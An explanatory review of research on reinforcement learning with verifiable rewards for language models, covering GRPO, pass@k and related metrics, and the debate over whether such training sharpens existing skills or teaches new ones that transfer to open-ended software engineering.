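# Does reinforcement learning on checkable math and coding tasks carry over to open-ended software engineering?

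## How training on checkable rewards works, and the two questions it raises

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains large language models on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as math problems with known answers or coding problems that come with tests. The model attempts a task, a separate program checks the attempt, and training then updates the model to make passing attempts more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open models, introduced the name. Until then, developers had mostly scored a model's responses with a second neural network trained on human preferences. *Tulu 3* replaced that network with a simple checking function that gave 10 points for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

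Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is now a routine stage in building coding models. But much of software engineering has no checker to supply those rewards, and researchers disagree about how well the gains carry over to that work. They also disagree about what the training teaches.

### The training loop

In each training step, the model receives a set of prompts, each containing the text of one task, and makes several complete attempts at each task, called rollouts. The rollouts differ because the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, according to probabilities it computes. A program called the verifier gives every rollout a score, called the reward. An optimization algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the token choices in the better rollouts more probable and those in the worse rollouts less probable. The next step begins with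 the adjusted model. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, gives an example of the present scale. Each step uses 1,568 prompts with 16 rollouts per prompt, and each rollout is between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens long. This stage of training cost $2.6 million for the larger of Xiaomi's two models.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the goal as maximizing an expected reward:

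J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ], with x drawn from D and y drawn from π_θ(· | x)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, D for the collection of tasks, x for a prompt, y for a rollout and π_θ for the probabilities the model gives to possible rollouts. The reward r is 1 if the verifier passes the rollout and 0 if it does not, so J is the average chance of passing. Some versions of this objective, including the one in *Tulu 3*, subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from the starting model.

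A reward of 1 means little without knowing how hard the task was. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, handles this by comparing each rollout with the others on the same prompt. The older standard algorithm, PPO, needed a second network about as large as the model itself to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

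Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

In a group of eight rollouts where two pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each passing rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the two passing rollouts and lowers the probability of every token in the other six, weighted by these advantages, and a cap limits how far one update can go. Because all the tokens in a rollout share its advantage, a mistake that the model later corrected in a passing rollout gains probability along with the correction.

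If only one of the eight had passed, its advantage would have been larger, about 2.65. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that with pass/fail rewards, a correct rollout's advantage is the square root of the ratio of wrong to correct rollouts.

### Groups that carry no signal

If all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. The same happens if all eight pass. Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026), in *ThinkPrior*, call these silent groups, and their frequency is easy to derive. Let q be the chance that a single rollout passes, and treat the rollouts as independent. All G pass with probability q^G, and all G fail with probability (1 − q)^G. The two cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add:

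P(silent) = q^G + (1 − q)^G

| Chance q that one rollout passes | Silent groups when G = 8 | Average rollouts spent per group with a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 8 |
| 0.1 | 43% | 14 |
| 0.05 | 66% | 24 |
| 0.001 | 99.2% | about 1,000 |

When Sha and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter math model on 250 problems and picked prompts at random, about 38% of the groups in the first ten steps were wasted because they gave no training signal.

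Hard problems rarely produce a training signal, though the signal is no weaker when they do. Sha and colleagues prove that the squared advantages in a mixed group add up to the same total whether one rollout passed or half of them did. Bigger groups help only slowly. With 64 rollouts per prompt, the number *DeepSeekMath* used, a problem at q = 0.001 still produces no signal 94% of the time. At q = 0, no amount of sampling helps. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the problems at or near q = 0 the dead zone. This zone is not small, as ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of that paper's set of hard problems within 16 attempts.

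The usual remedy is to throw silent groups away and keep sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. In *DAPO* this was the last of several changes to the algorithm, and it lifted the score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, from 42% to 50%. But the filter does nothing for the problems it discards. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that it tilts training toward a band of middling difficulty, because very hard prompts almost always end up in the discarded pile. (Rewards that give partial credit can rank failed attempts against each other, which is another way around the silence.)

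All problems share the same parameters, so an update from an easier problem may also raise q, the chance of success, on a harder one. If q rises from 0.001 to 0.05, a third of the groups on that problem start to provide a training signal. Much of the argument over what RLVR can teach is about how often this happens.

### Other ways to train a model

Reinforcement learning comes late in a model's training. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text (30 trillion tokens for Xiaomi's larger model). Supervised fine-tuning continues with the same kind of prediction on a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically good answers to the kinds of requests users make. Distillation is fine-tuning on a stronger model's output.

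*DeepSeekMath* describes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with one formula, in which each method multiplies the push toward a piece of text by a weight. Fine-tuning gives every example a weight of 1. GRPO uses the advantage, which can be negative, so the model also moves away from its own mistakes. More importantly, a distilled model trains on another model's solutions, which it might never have found itself, whereas reinforcement learning uses only what the model already samples. Yue and colleagues therefore think distillation can give a model new reasoning patterns, but doubt that current RLVR methods can.

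Finished models usually mix these methods. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) first applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, and the average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company trained its released model on thousands of example conversations, then with reinforcement learning, then with more fine-tuning, and then with a second round of reinforcement learning. It also distilled the results into several smaller models. A high score from the released model or one of the smaller ones is therefore weak evidence of what reinforcement learning does by itself. Measuring that requires comparing the same model before and after. Here, "base model" means the model as it stood when the reinforcement learning in question began, whether it was fresh from pretraining or already heavily tuned.

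### From a math answer to a repository

The loop is the same for each kind of task except for the verifier and the length of the rollout. For math problems, DeepSeek-AI had the model put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a simple rule could compare it with the known result. *DAPO* rewrote its problems so that every answer was a whole number, changing an answer of the form (a + √b)/c, for example, to a + b + c. For contest programs, the verifier compiles the code and runs it on a set of test cases. Neither kind of verifier checks how the model reached its answer.

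Tasks in an existing project require a more complex setup. The model works on the project's repository through a harness, the software that supplies its tools, prompts and control loop. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) developed the format that most such tasks still follow. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 Python projects and ran each project's tests before and after the human programmer's change. Fail-to-pass tests, which failed before the change and passed after it, check the requested behavior. Pass-to-pass tests, which passed both times, check that existing behavior still works. A solution counts only if it passes every test of both kinds. Filtering left 2,294 tasks, with a median of 51 pass-to-pass tests per task.

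Jimenez and colleagues designed this to evaluate models, and trainers have since used it to produce rewards. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes AI agents that turn changes from real repositories into training tasks. Each task is checked to confirm that its verifier fails before the reference change and passes after it. In *Maco-RL* (2026), some tasks start from a product requirements document, and the reward is 1 only if all the required tests pass.

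A single pass-or-fail result captures little of a long piece of work. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, note that a rollout that found the right code and nearly fixed it gets the same zero as one that achieved almost nothing. The tests can also be wrong. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SETA*, generated thousands of command-line tasks and found that some tests enforced conventions that were not in the instructions. They had a separate AI judge audit the tasks on which every rollout failed, and it rejected 94 as badly designed. That is only about 2%, but all 94 had passed the usual automatic checks.

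### What makes engineering open-ended

Suppose a company asks for offline support in its existing note-taking app. The request doesn't specify which notes the phone should store, whose version to keep if two people edit the same note while disconnected, or whether notes should stay on the device after the user logs out. Whoever builds the feature has to notice these gaps, and then ask or decide.

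Tests can check part of the result. A test can cut the network, save a note, reconnect and confirm that the note reached the server. It is much harder to test whether the warning about conflicting edits makes sense to a user, or whether the synchronization code is where the next programmer would look for it. If the company wants to add shared folders a year later, someone may have to rewrite the offline code, but any reward for the original change will have been set long before then.

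From here on, "open-ended engineering" means software work whose requirements are incomplete, whose quality no test suite fully captures, or whose code must support later changes. This is a matter of degree. A repository task is more open-ended than a contest problem because the model has to find its way around real code and avoid breaking it, but it can still be far from open-ended. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a model on 1,000 repository tasks whose specifications spell out edge cases, exact interfaces, output formats and what must stay unchanged. In the offline-support example, working out those details is a large part of the job.

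### The two questions

The first question is what the model learns. In *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) write that reinforcement learning may either uncover successful behavior that the starting model rarely shows or concentrate probability on solutions it could already reach easily. In this report, sharpening means raising the probability of solutions the base model could already produce, and expansion means solving problems that the base model does not solve within a stated, large number of attempts.

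Whether training seems to add a new skill or sharpen an existing one depends on how many attempts the base model gets. A base model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries will probably fail if it gets 100 attempts, and will almost certainly succeed if it gets 10,000. If training then raises its success rate to one half, this looks like a new skill if the base model got 100 attempts, and like sharpening if it got 10,000. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

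The second question is how far the learning transfers. Transfer means improvement on tasks that differ from the training tasks in a stated respect, such as the subject, the harness, how long the job is or how vague the request is. The same training can look broad or narrow depending on which difference is tested. *DeepSeekMath* used only questions related to two sets of math problems, and the model also improved on all the other math benchmarks in the evaluation, including some in Chinese. In *Tulu 3*, RLVR on math and instruction-following raised the smallest model's score on grade-school math from 84.3% to 87.6%, while its average over a wide range of benchmarks rose from 64.4 to 64.8.

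Answering one question does not answer the other. A base model might rerun a project's tests before handing in its work one time in three, and training might make it do so nearly every time. The model would have learned nothing new, but the habit would help in almost any repository, including the note-taking app's. Mehta and colleagues interpret their own results similarly. Their model improved on all six outside benchmarks they tried. After comparing its rollouts with the base model's, they concluded that "a way of finishing work" had carried over, since the base model already had most of the knowledge. Their scores come from one attempt per task, so they don't show whether the base model would have succeeded with enough tries.

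The opposite case is just as possible. A model might learn an algorithmic technique that its base model never produced in thousands of attempts, and use it to solve a whole family of contest problems. That would count as expansion under any reasonable sampling budget, but it wouldn't help the model decide whose edit to keep when two phones come back online with conflicting changes.

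## What pass@k measures and what it misses

Pass@k comes from research on code generation, where a program can check any number of attempts by running tests on them. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark's pass@k score is the average of this value over its problems. At k = 1, the score is the average success rate, which RLVR maximizes on its training tasks.

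Evaluators don't know p and have to estimate pass@k from samples. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator that later studies use. They drew n attempts per problem (200 in their case), counted the c correct ones and computed

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no correct one. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, and k = 3, it is 56/120, so the estimate is 53%. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into the first formula gives only 49%. That shortcut is too low on average, because overestimates of p raise the result by less than underestimates lower it.

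The estimate is least stable at the largest k, where most of the dispute lies. Yue and colleagues set n, the number of attempts sampled per problem, equal to the largest k on each of their curves, typically 128, 256 or 1,024. If exactly one attempt in 1,024 succeeds, the estimate for that problem is 50% at k = 512 and 100% at k = 1,024. AIME has 30 problems a year, so a single lucky attempt can raise the score at the largest k by more than three percentage points.

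### Why the curves can cross

In a hypothetical benchmark with two problems, A and B, the base model solves A with probability 0.30 and B with probability 0.02. After training, it solves A with probability 0.90 and never solves B.

| k | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 2 | 27.5% | 49.5% |
| 6 | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| 7 | 52.5% | 50.0% |
| 32 | 73.8% | 50.0% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50.0% |

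The curves cross between k = 6 and k = 7. At large k both models are almost certain to solve A, so the comparison depends on B. Training raised the success rate by 60 points on A and lowered it by 2 on B, so the average rose by 29 points while the number of solvable problems fell from two to one. The training objective is the expected number of passes, which gives no extra weight to preserving rare solutions.

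Yue and colleagues found such crossings in many pairs of real models. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues give the same explanation as in the example, that training pushes the success rate toward 100% on some problems and toward zero on others. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems the base model rarely solves.

Pass@k is most sensitive to problems with a success rate of around 1/k. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) shows this with an example in which training raises every success rate by a fifth. For a problem that the model solves once in 512 attempts, pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%, while pass@1 rises by only 0.04 points. For a problem that it solves half the time, pass@1 rises by 10 points and pass@512 stays at about 100%.

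The example also assumes a success rate of zero, which no experiment could establish. Wang and colleagues point out that 128 straight failures show only, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 2.3%. They treat problems below that rate as beyond the model. By their rule the base model can't solve B either, although it would almost certainly do so within 256 attempts. If the trained model's chance on B were 0.1% rather than zero, its pass@256 would be 61% and would keep rising with more attempts. A crossing therefore shows that some problems have become harder for the model to solve, but not that it can no longer solve them.

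### Attempts, temperature and reliability

Success rates also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads its choices over possible tokens. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 was best for pass@100, since variety helps when only one attempt has to succeed. Comparing two models at the same temperature can therefore favor one of them. Yue and colleagues used 0.6 for both the base model and the trained model. To check whether this put the trained model at a disadvantage, they raised its temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but was still lower than the base model's.

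With unlimited attempts, pass@k stops measuring anything useful, because a language model gives every token some probability and so has some chance of producing a correct solution to any problem. Yue and colleagues concede that even picking tokens uniformly at random would eventually produce one, though with a vocabulary of 150,000, the chance of producing a particular 1,000-token solution is about 1 in 10^5,176 per attempt. Their own settings do rule some texts out, because they drop the least likely tokens at each step. They reply that the base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run. That is reasonable, but it means that whether a model "can solve" a problem depends on how many attempts it is allowed.

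In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) instead propose specifying how reliably a model must solve a problem. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. In the two-problem example, the base model covers both problems at τ = 0.01, one at τ = 0.2 and neither at τ = 0.5, while the trained model covers one at all three levels. Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weights k(1 − τ)^(k − 1). At k = 256, about 92% of the weight is on values of τ below 0.01.

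Whether a trained model outperforms its base model can depend on the measure. Dragoi and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on several kinds of math puzzle and tested it on variants that differed from the training set. The base model solved 15% of the test problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, and 1% in at least four-fifths. After training with GRPO, those figures were 23% and 12%. But on one puzzle type, the base model's pass@k was well above that of all the trained models at large k.

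### Lucky guesses

Math benchmarks usually check only the final answer, and every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts, and a model that can narrow the range will do better without solving the problem. One set of probability problems that Dragoi and colleagues used had only 30 different answers, and the base model reached 100% after 8,192 attempts. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at k = 32 because larger values give flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer by luck.

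A correct program is much harder to guess than a math answer because it has to produce the right output on every test input. Yue and colleagues consider this nearly impossible to do by luck. A wrong program can pass weak tests, but that is a fault in the verifier, and exploiting it doesn't require more attempts.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that guessing explains why base models catch up on math. Their metric, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both its answer and its chain of thought (the reasoning written out before the answer) are correct. The estimator is unchanged, except that c is now the number of attempts that meet both conditions.

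The two AIME contests alone produced more than 100,000 attempts, too many for people to read, so Wen and colleagues used a language model with eight billion parameters to judge them. They told it to look for calculation errors, invalid logic, misused concepts and missing steps, and then to answer yes or no. It judged each solution three times, and they reported results for solutions that got at least one yes, a majority, or all three. They also read some of the rejected solutions themselves. In one, the base model assumed that a rhombus was a square and still arrived at 480, the right answer.

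They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which the *DAPO* team had made by training that base model on 17,000 math problems. On ordinary pass@K, the base model caught up as K grew. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The gap was smaller on two easier benchmarks, MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model could reach most answers through correct reasoning given enough attempts. On Minerva, which contains many physics questions, the trained model showed no improvement.

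Wen and colleagues repeated the AIME judging with a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and published the counts for each problem. The table shows how many of the 30 problems each model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, with reasoning judged by the majority rule.

| | Base, right answer | Base, approved reasoning | Trained, right answer | Trained, approved reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26 | 15 | 27 | 23 |
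| AIME 2025 | 23 | 9 | 26 | 23 |

Some of the trained model's successes may be judging errors. On one 2024 problem, it gave the right answer 483 times, but the judge approved only one solution. A judge that wrongly approves one solution in 500 could easily produce that result. The gap remains if we count only problems with more than five approved solutions, which leaves the trained model with 20 and 16 and the base model with 11 and 8. On one 2025 problem, the base model gave the right answer 160 times without a single approved solution, which looks more like a flawed shortcut that happens to work than like luck.

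For code, Wen and colleagues used ordinary pass@K. They compared AceReason-Nemotron-7B with the distilled model it started from on six versions of LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. With up to 1,024 attempts, the trained model was clearly ahead on most versions. Skywork-OR1-7B, trained from the same distilled model, also kept its lead on the one version they tried, because of its results on the medium and hard problems. In math, though, the Skywork training gave no clear advantage at large K, even when the reasoning had to be correct.

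### Why rewarding answers could improve reasoning

Wen and colleagues also offer a theory of how a reward for the answer alone could favor sound reasoning. Let p_c be the share of rollouts with a correct chain of thought. Let α be the chance that a correct chain leads to the right answer, and β the chance that a flawed one does. They assume that α is greater than β. In a large group, the average advantages under GRPO are then

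correct chain: (1 − p_c)(α − β) / σ

flawed chain: −p_c(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If 20% of the chains are correct, α is 0.9 and β is 0.1, a correct chain has an average advantage of +1.46 and a flawed one −0.36. Training therefore makes correct chains more common, even though the verifier never looks at them.

This holds only on average. In the same example, a flawed chain that reaches the right answer gets the same advantage as a sound one, +1.69. When Wen and colleagues reran the *DAPO* training, the model eventually answered many training questions correctly almost every time, but the judge approved only about 70% of those solutions on the median question. Groups with only right answers provide no training signal, so they can't correct the remaining errors. If a bias in the base model made flawed chains more likely than sound ones to reach the right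 answer, training would reinforce the flaw.

The theory also requires correct chains to appear in the samples, so it explains sharpening, in which sound reasoning becomes more frequent where it already occurs. Wen and colleagues say their theorem doesn't cover generalization, meaning whether the model can learn to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

### Checking the reasoning

CoT-Pass@k results depend on how well the judge model checks the reasoning. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) changed one number in the middle of each of 720 correct solutions, leaving the final answer alone. The eight-billion-parameter judge that Wen and colleagues had used accepted 92% of the altered solutions, compared with 90% of the originals. Two larger judges also failed to detect the changes. Requiring approved reasoning lowered scores by 19.7 points on average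 for models from the same family as Wen and colleagues' base model, but by only 4.1 points for newer models.

Mistaking a rhombus for a square is a much bigger error than a single wrong number, which may leave the rest of the argument sound. The audit is therefore better evidence that the judges approve too many solutions than that they were wrong to reject the base model's. But they may also have rejected some correct solutions for being terse, because their instructions count missing steps as errors and the base model writes briefly. On the training questions, the base model's approved solutions had a median length of 862 tokens, against 2,266 for the trained model's.

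One of Wen and colleagues' experiments doesn't rely on the judge. They fine-tuned the base model on the trained model's solutions to the training questions, and the fine-tuned model nearly matched the trained model's pass@1 on AIME. Fine-tuning on the base model's own solutions helped only a little. The trained model's reasoning was evidently better training data, but this is weak evidence about which problems the base model could solve with enough attempts.

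Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection that correct answers might be lucky guesses, so they read solutions by hand. They picked problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, where luck should matter most. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the base model solved 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one solution with correct reasoning. The trained model had 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that a model could occasionally answer without writing out any reasoning, which left 18 of the 30. The base model solved 7 of these in fewer than 5% of attempts. Excluding one ambiguous case, 5 of the remaining 6 had at least one solution with correct reasoning, compared with 4 of 6 for the trained model. On visual math problems, the result was 7 of 8 for both models.

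Wen and colleagues' closest comparable count is less favorable to the base model. On AIME 2024, the base model got the right answer to 17 problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and at least one solution passed gpt-oss-120b's check for only 7 of them. The results don't contradict each other, because the two studies used base models of different sizes and Yue and colleagues had removed the problems that were easiest to guess. Together they suggest guessing inflates a base model's AIME score at large k, perhaps by a lot, but some of its rare correct answers come from valid reasoning.

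Guessing can't explain every crossing, though. In one experiment, He and colleagues used GRPO to train a model to write proofs in Lean, where a program checks every step, so a flawed proof can't pass. On 200 theorems held out from training, the trained model was far ahead for up to 16 attempts, but the base model had overtaken it by 512. Yue and colleagues also saw the curves cross on code, using different models from those Wen and colleagues tested on code.

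### What a rare solution is worth

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, which is useful in practice only if someone can pick out the correct attempt. Chen and colleagues' best model solved 37.7% of a set of short programming problems with one attempt each. When they generated 100 attempts per problem and used the benchmark's own tests to choose among them, it solved 77.5%. It solved only 44.5% when they instead chose the attempt to whose tokens the model had assigned the highest probability on average, so most of the gain from sampling more came from having the tests.

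Rare solutions are useful when a reliable verifier exists. A model with a 2% success rate on a Lean proof needs 50 attempts on average to produce a correct one, and the checker identifies it without human effort. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) notes that rare solutions also keep a hard problem learnable. In the two-problem example, about 15% of groups of eight rollouts from the base model would include a success on B, compared with none from the trained model.

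Without a verifier, a rare solution is much less useful. Taking the most common answer can solve problem A for the base model if its wrong answers are scattered, but a solution that appears 2% of the time will almost never be the most common. Repository benchmarks can hide this difficulty because their fail-to-pass tests come from a change that a human programmer has already finished. A developer asking for that change for the first time usually doesn't have those tests. At a 2% success rate, a reviewer would have to read dozens of versions of the note-taking app's offline support to find a good one, and might not recognize it.

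## The case that reinforcement learning only sharpens existing skills

The argument that RLVR teaches a model nothing new has three premises:

1. Training reinforces only what the model itself samples.
2. Anything the model samples was already possible for the base model.
3. Given enough attempts, the base model solves at least as many problems as the trained one.

The conclusion is that training gives a model no new abilities and only makes it use its existing ones more reliably. The first two premises are about how the training works. The third is an experimental claim that Yue and colleagues made in April 2025 after comparing nine pairs of base and trained models.

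### Base models with many attempts

For math, Yue and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and LLaMA-3.1-8B. The open project SimpleRLZoo had trained these models with GRPO on grade-school and competition problems, rewarding only correct answers. They also tested two other trained models that did well on AIME, Oat-Zero-7B and the 32-billion-parameter model from *DAPO*. They ran the models on six math benchmarks with up to 16,384 tokens per attempt, and gave the base models no worked examples in the prompt.

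The base models trailed the trained ones at first but overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. The clearest case was the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on Minerva, where the base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts per problem. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

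The two code models tested were CodeR1-Zero-Qwen2.5-7B, which had trained for 832 steps on 12,000 programming problems, and DeepCoder-14B, which started from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Their curves looked much like those for math, as did the curves for a vision model trained on geometry problems with diagrams. The trained and base models didn't solve exactly the same problems, though. In one stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the CodeR1 model failed four that its base model could solve and solved one that the base model couldn't.

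Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with six different algorithms, including GRPO, PPO and *DAPO*, on 2,000 competition problems. On 821 held-out problems, pass@1 rose from 10% to between 24% and 28%. With 256 attempts, the six trained models scored between 67.0% and 69.7%, and the base model scored 69.1%. So the choice of algorithm made little difference, but this is also weaker evidence of shrinkage than the other comparisons. Three of the six were slightly ahead of the base model, and on MATH-500 all six were. A clear loss appeared only when they kept training with GRPO:

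| GRPO steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, held-out problems | pass@256, held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Over the last 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only by 3 on held-out problems, while pass@256 fell by more than 4 points. Much of the later training went into memorizing or over-practicing the training set.

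These are early results on small models with little training. Each training step used 1,024 rollouts of at most 8,192 tokens, while a step in Xiaomi's recent training uses about 25,000 rollouts that are more than ten times as long. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the methods of the time and suggest that better exploration or many rounds of interaction with an environment might change it.

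Later studies of small models have mostly found smaller gaps. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems. It scored 9.5 points higher than its base model with one attempt, but with 256 attempts the two were nearly level, at 61.4% and 61.6%. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) counted the problems each model solved at least once, allowing up to 8,192 attempts in math and 2,048 elsewhere (half as many for the 14-billion-parameter models).

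| Trained model | Both solve | Only the base model solves | Only the trained model solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 2,400 | 163 | 36 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 56 | 28 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 86 | 26 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 23 | 8 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 23 | 16 |

Losses outnumber gains in every row, but the trained models lost only 1% to 6% of what their base models could solve. Some of these differences are probably luck, since a model that solves a problem once in 8,192 attempts could easily fail to solve it in another 8,192. The claim that base models catch up is therefore well supported for small models, but whether base models pull ahead depends on the model, the benchmark and the length of training. The main evidence on the other side comes from tasks on which the base model never catches up.

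### The contrast with distillation

Yue and colleagues ran the same test on a distilled model, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek-AI had fine-tuned on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. It scored well above the base model at every k, while Oat-Zero-7B, which was trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning, did not. Yue and colleagues therefore think distillation, unlike current RLVR, can introduce new reasoning patterns.

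Wu and colleagues found a similar contrast when they compared supervised fine-tuning with DAPO training, again starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On Minerva, the base model solved 63.2% of the problems within 256 attempts. Fine-tuning raised this to 66.9%, while DAPO training lowered it to 55.2%. The DAPO model was still better on the first attempt (40.8% against 36.0%). On AIME 2024, however, the DAPO model was slightly ahead at 256 attempts.

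The contrast is real, but the two methods provide unequal amounts of information. A distilled model receives thousands of complete solutions from a much larger model, while a model in RLVR gets one pass-or-fail result per rollout. Much of DeepSeek-R1's own skill also came from reinforcement learning. Any patterns it passed on that were new to the distilled model were either already in R1's base model or produced by R1's training, and the distilled model's scores can't show which.

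### Can training reach what the base model never samples?

*The Invisible Leash* turns the first two premises into a theorem. Let q be the base model's probabilities and π_θ the trained model's. The support of a model is the set of correct outputs to which it gives a probability above zero. For every prompt x, the theorem states

support of π_θ(· | x) ⊆ support of q(· | x)

The reasoning is that an output with zero probability never appears in a rollout, so it never earns a reward and no update can raise its probability.

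The theorem barely constrains real language models. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, these models never assign any text a probability of exactly zero, so every correct output is already within the base model's support. Distillation can't go outside that support either, so the theorem can't explain why distillation and reinforcement learning behave differently.

The premise that training reinforces only what the model samples is also less limiting than it sounds. The base model generates only the first batch of rollouts, and a solution it had almost no chance of producing may be rare but possible after a hundred training steps. Updates can also raise the probability of texts the model never sampled, because the same parameters determine the probability of every text and because lowering the probability of failed attempts leaves more for everything else.

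Wu and colleagues therefore offer a second version, in which an output counts as reachable only if its probability exceeds a small threshold such as 1 in 10,000. They prove that after an update the model gives an unreachable output a probability of at most

γ + (1 − γ) e^β (τ + √(2δ))

where γ is the share of deliberate exploration, β is how strongly the reward counts, τ is a small cutoff and δ limits how far the model had already moved from the base model, measured by KL divergence. Even with γ, β and τ all at zero, the bound is 20% when δ = 0.02 and reaches 100% when δ = 0.5, at which point it rules nothing out. Divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer, so a 6,000-token answer reaches 0.5 with an average of less than 0.0001 per token. The bound restricts only models that have barely changed, and many RLVR recipes, including *DAPO*, set no such limit.

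If training sharpened a model perfectly, it would multiply the probability of every correct solution to a problem by the same factor, which is never less than 1. Wu and colleagues prove in the paper's appendix that pass@k could then not fall at any k. When trained models do fail on problems they could solve before, the cause must therefore be the imperfections of real training, such as small groups of rollouts and shared parameters. These losses don't show that a model has learned nothing new, since it can forget some solutions while it learns others.

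### Gains from meaningless rewards

If a model improves when the reward contains no information about the right answer, the improvement must come from something it already had. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500. Rewarding correct answers for 300 steps added 29.1 points. Rewarding a particular wrong answer to each question added 24.1, rewarding each rollout by coin toss added 21.4, and rewarding any boxed answer added 13.8.

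They traced part of this to the Qwen math models' habit of writing Python code as they reason, even though they can't run it. Before training, 65% of the model's answers contained code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. After training with any of the rewards, about 90% or more contained code. But the habit can't be the whole explanation. If those two accuracies had stayed the same, using code in 90% of answers would have raised the score by only about 8 points, and using it in every answer by less than 12.

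The version of *Spurious Rewards* presented at ICML attributes the effect of coin-toss rewards, which should cancel out on average, to the cap that GRPO puts on each update. It finds that this cap can favor behavior that was already common. With a 20% cap, for example, updates stop raising a token's probability once it has gone from 1% to 1.2%, but the cap never limits increases for a token that starts at 90%, because 20% more would exceed 100%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead concludes that capped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's output is.

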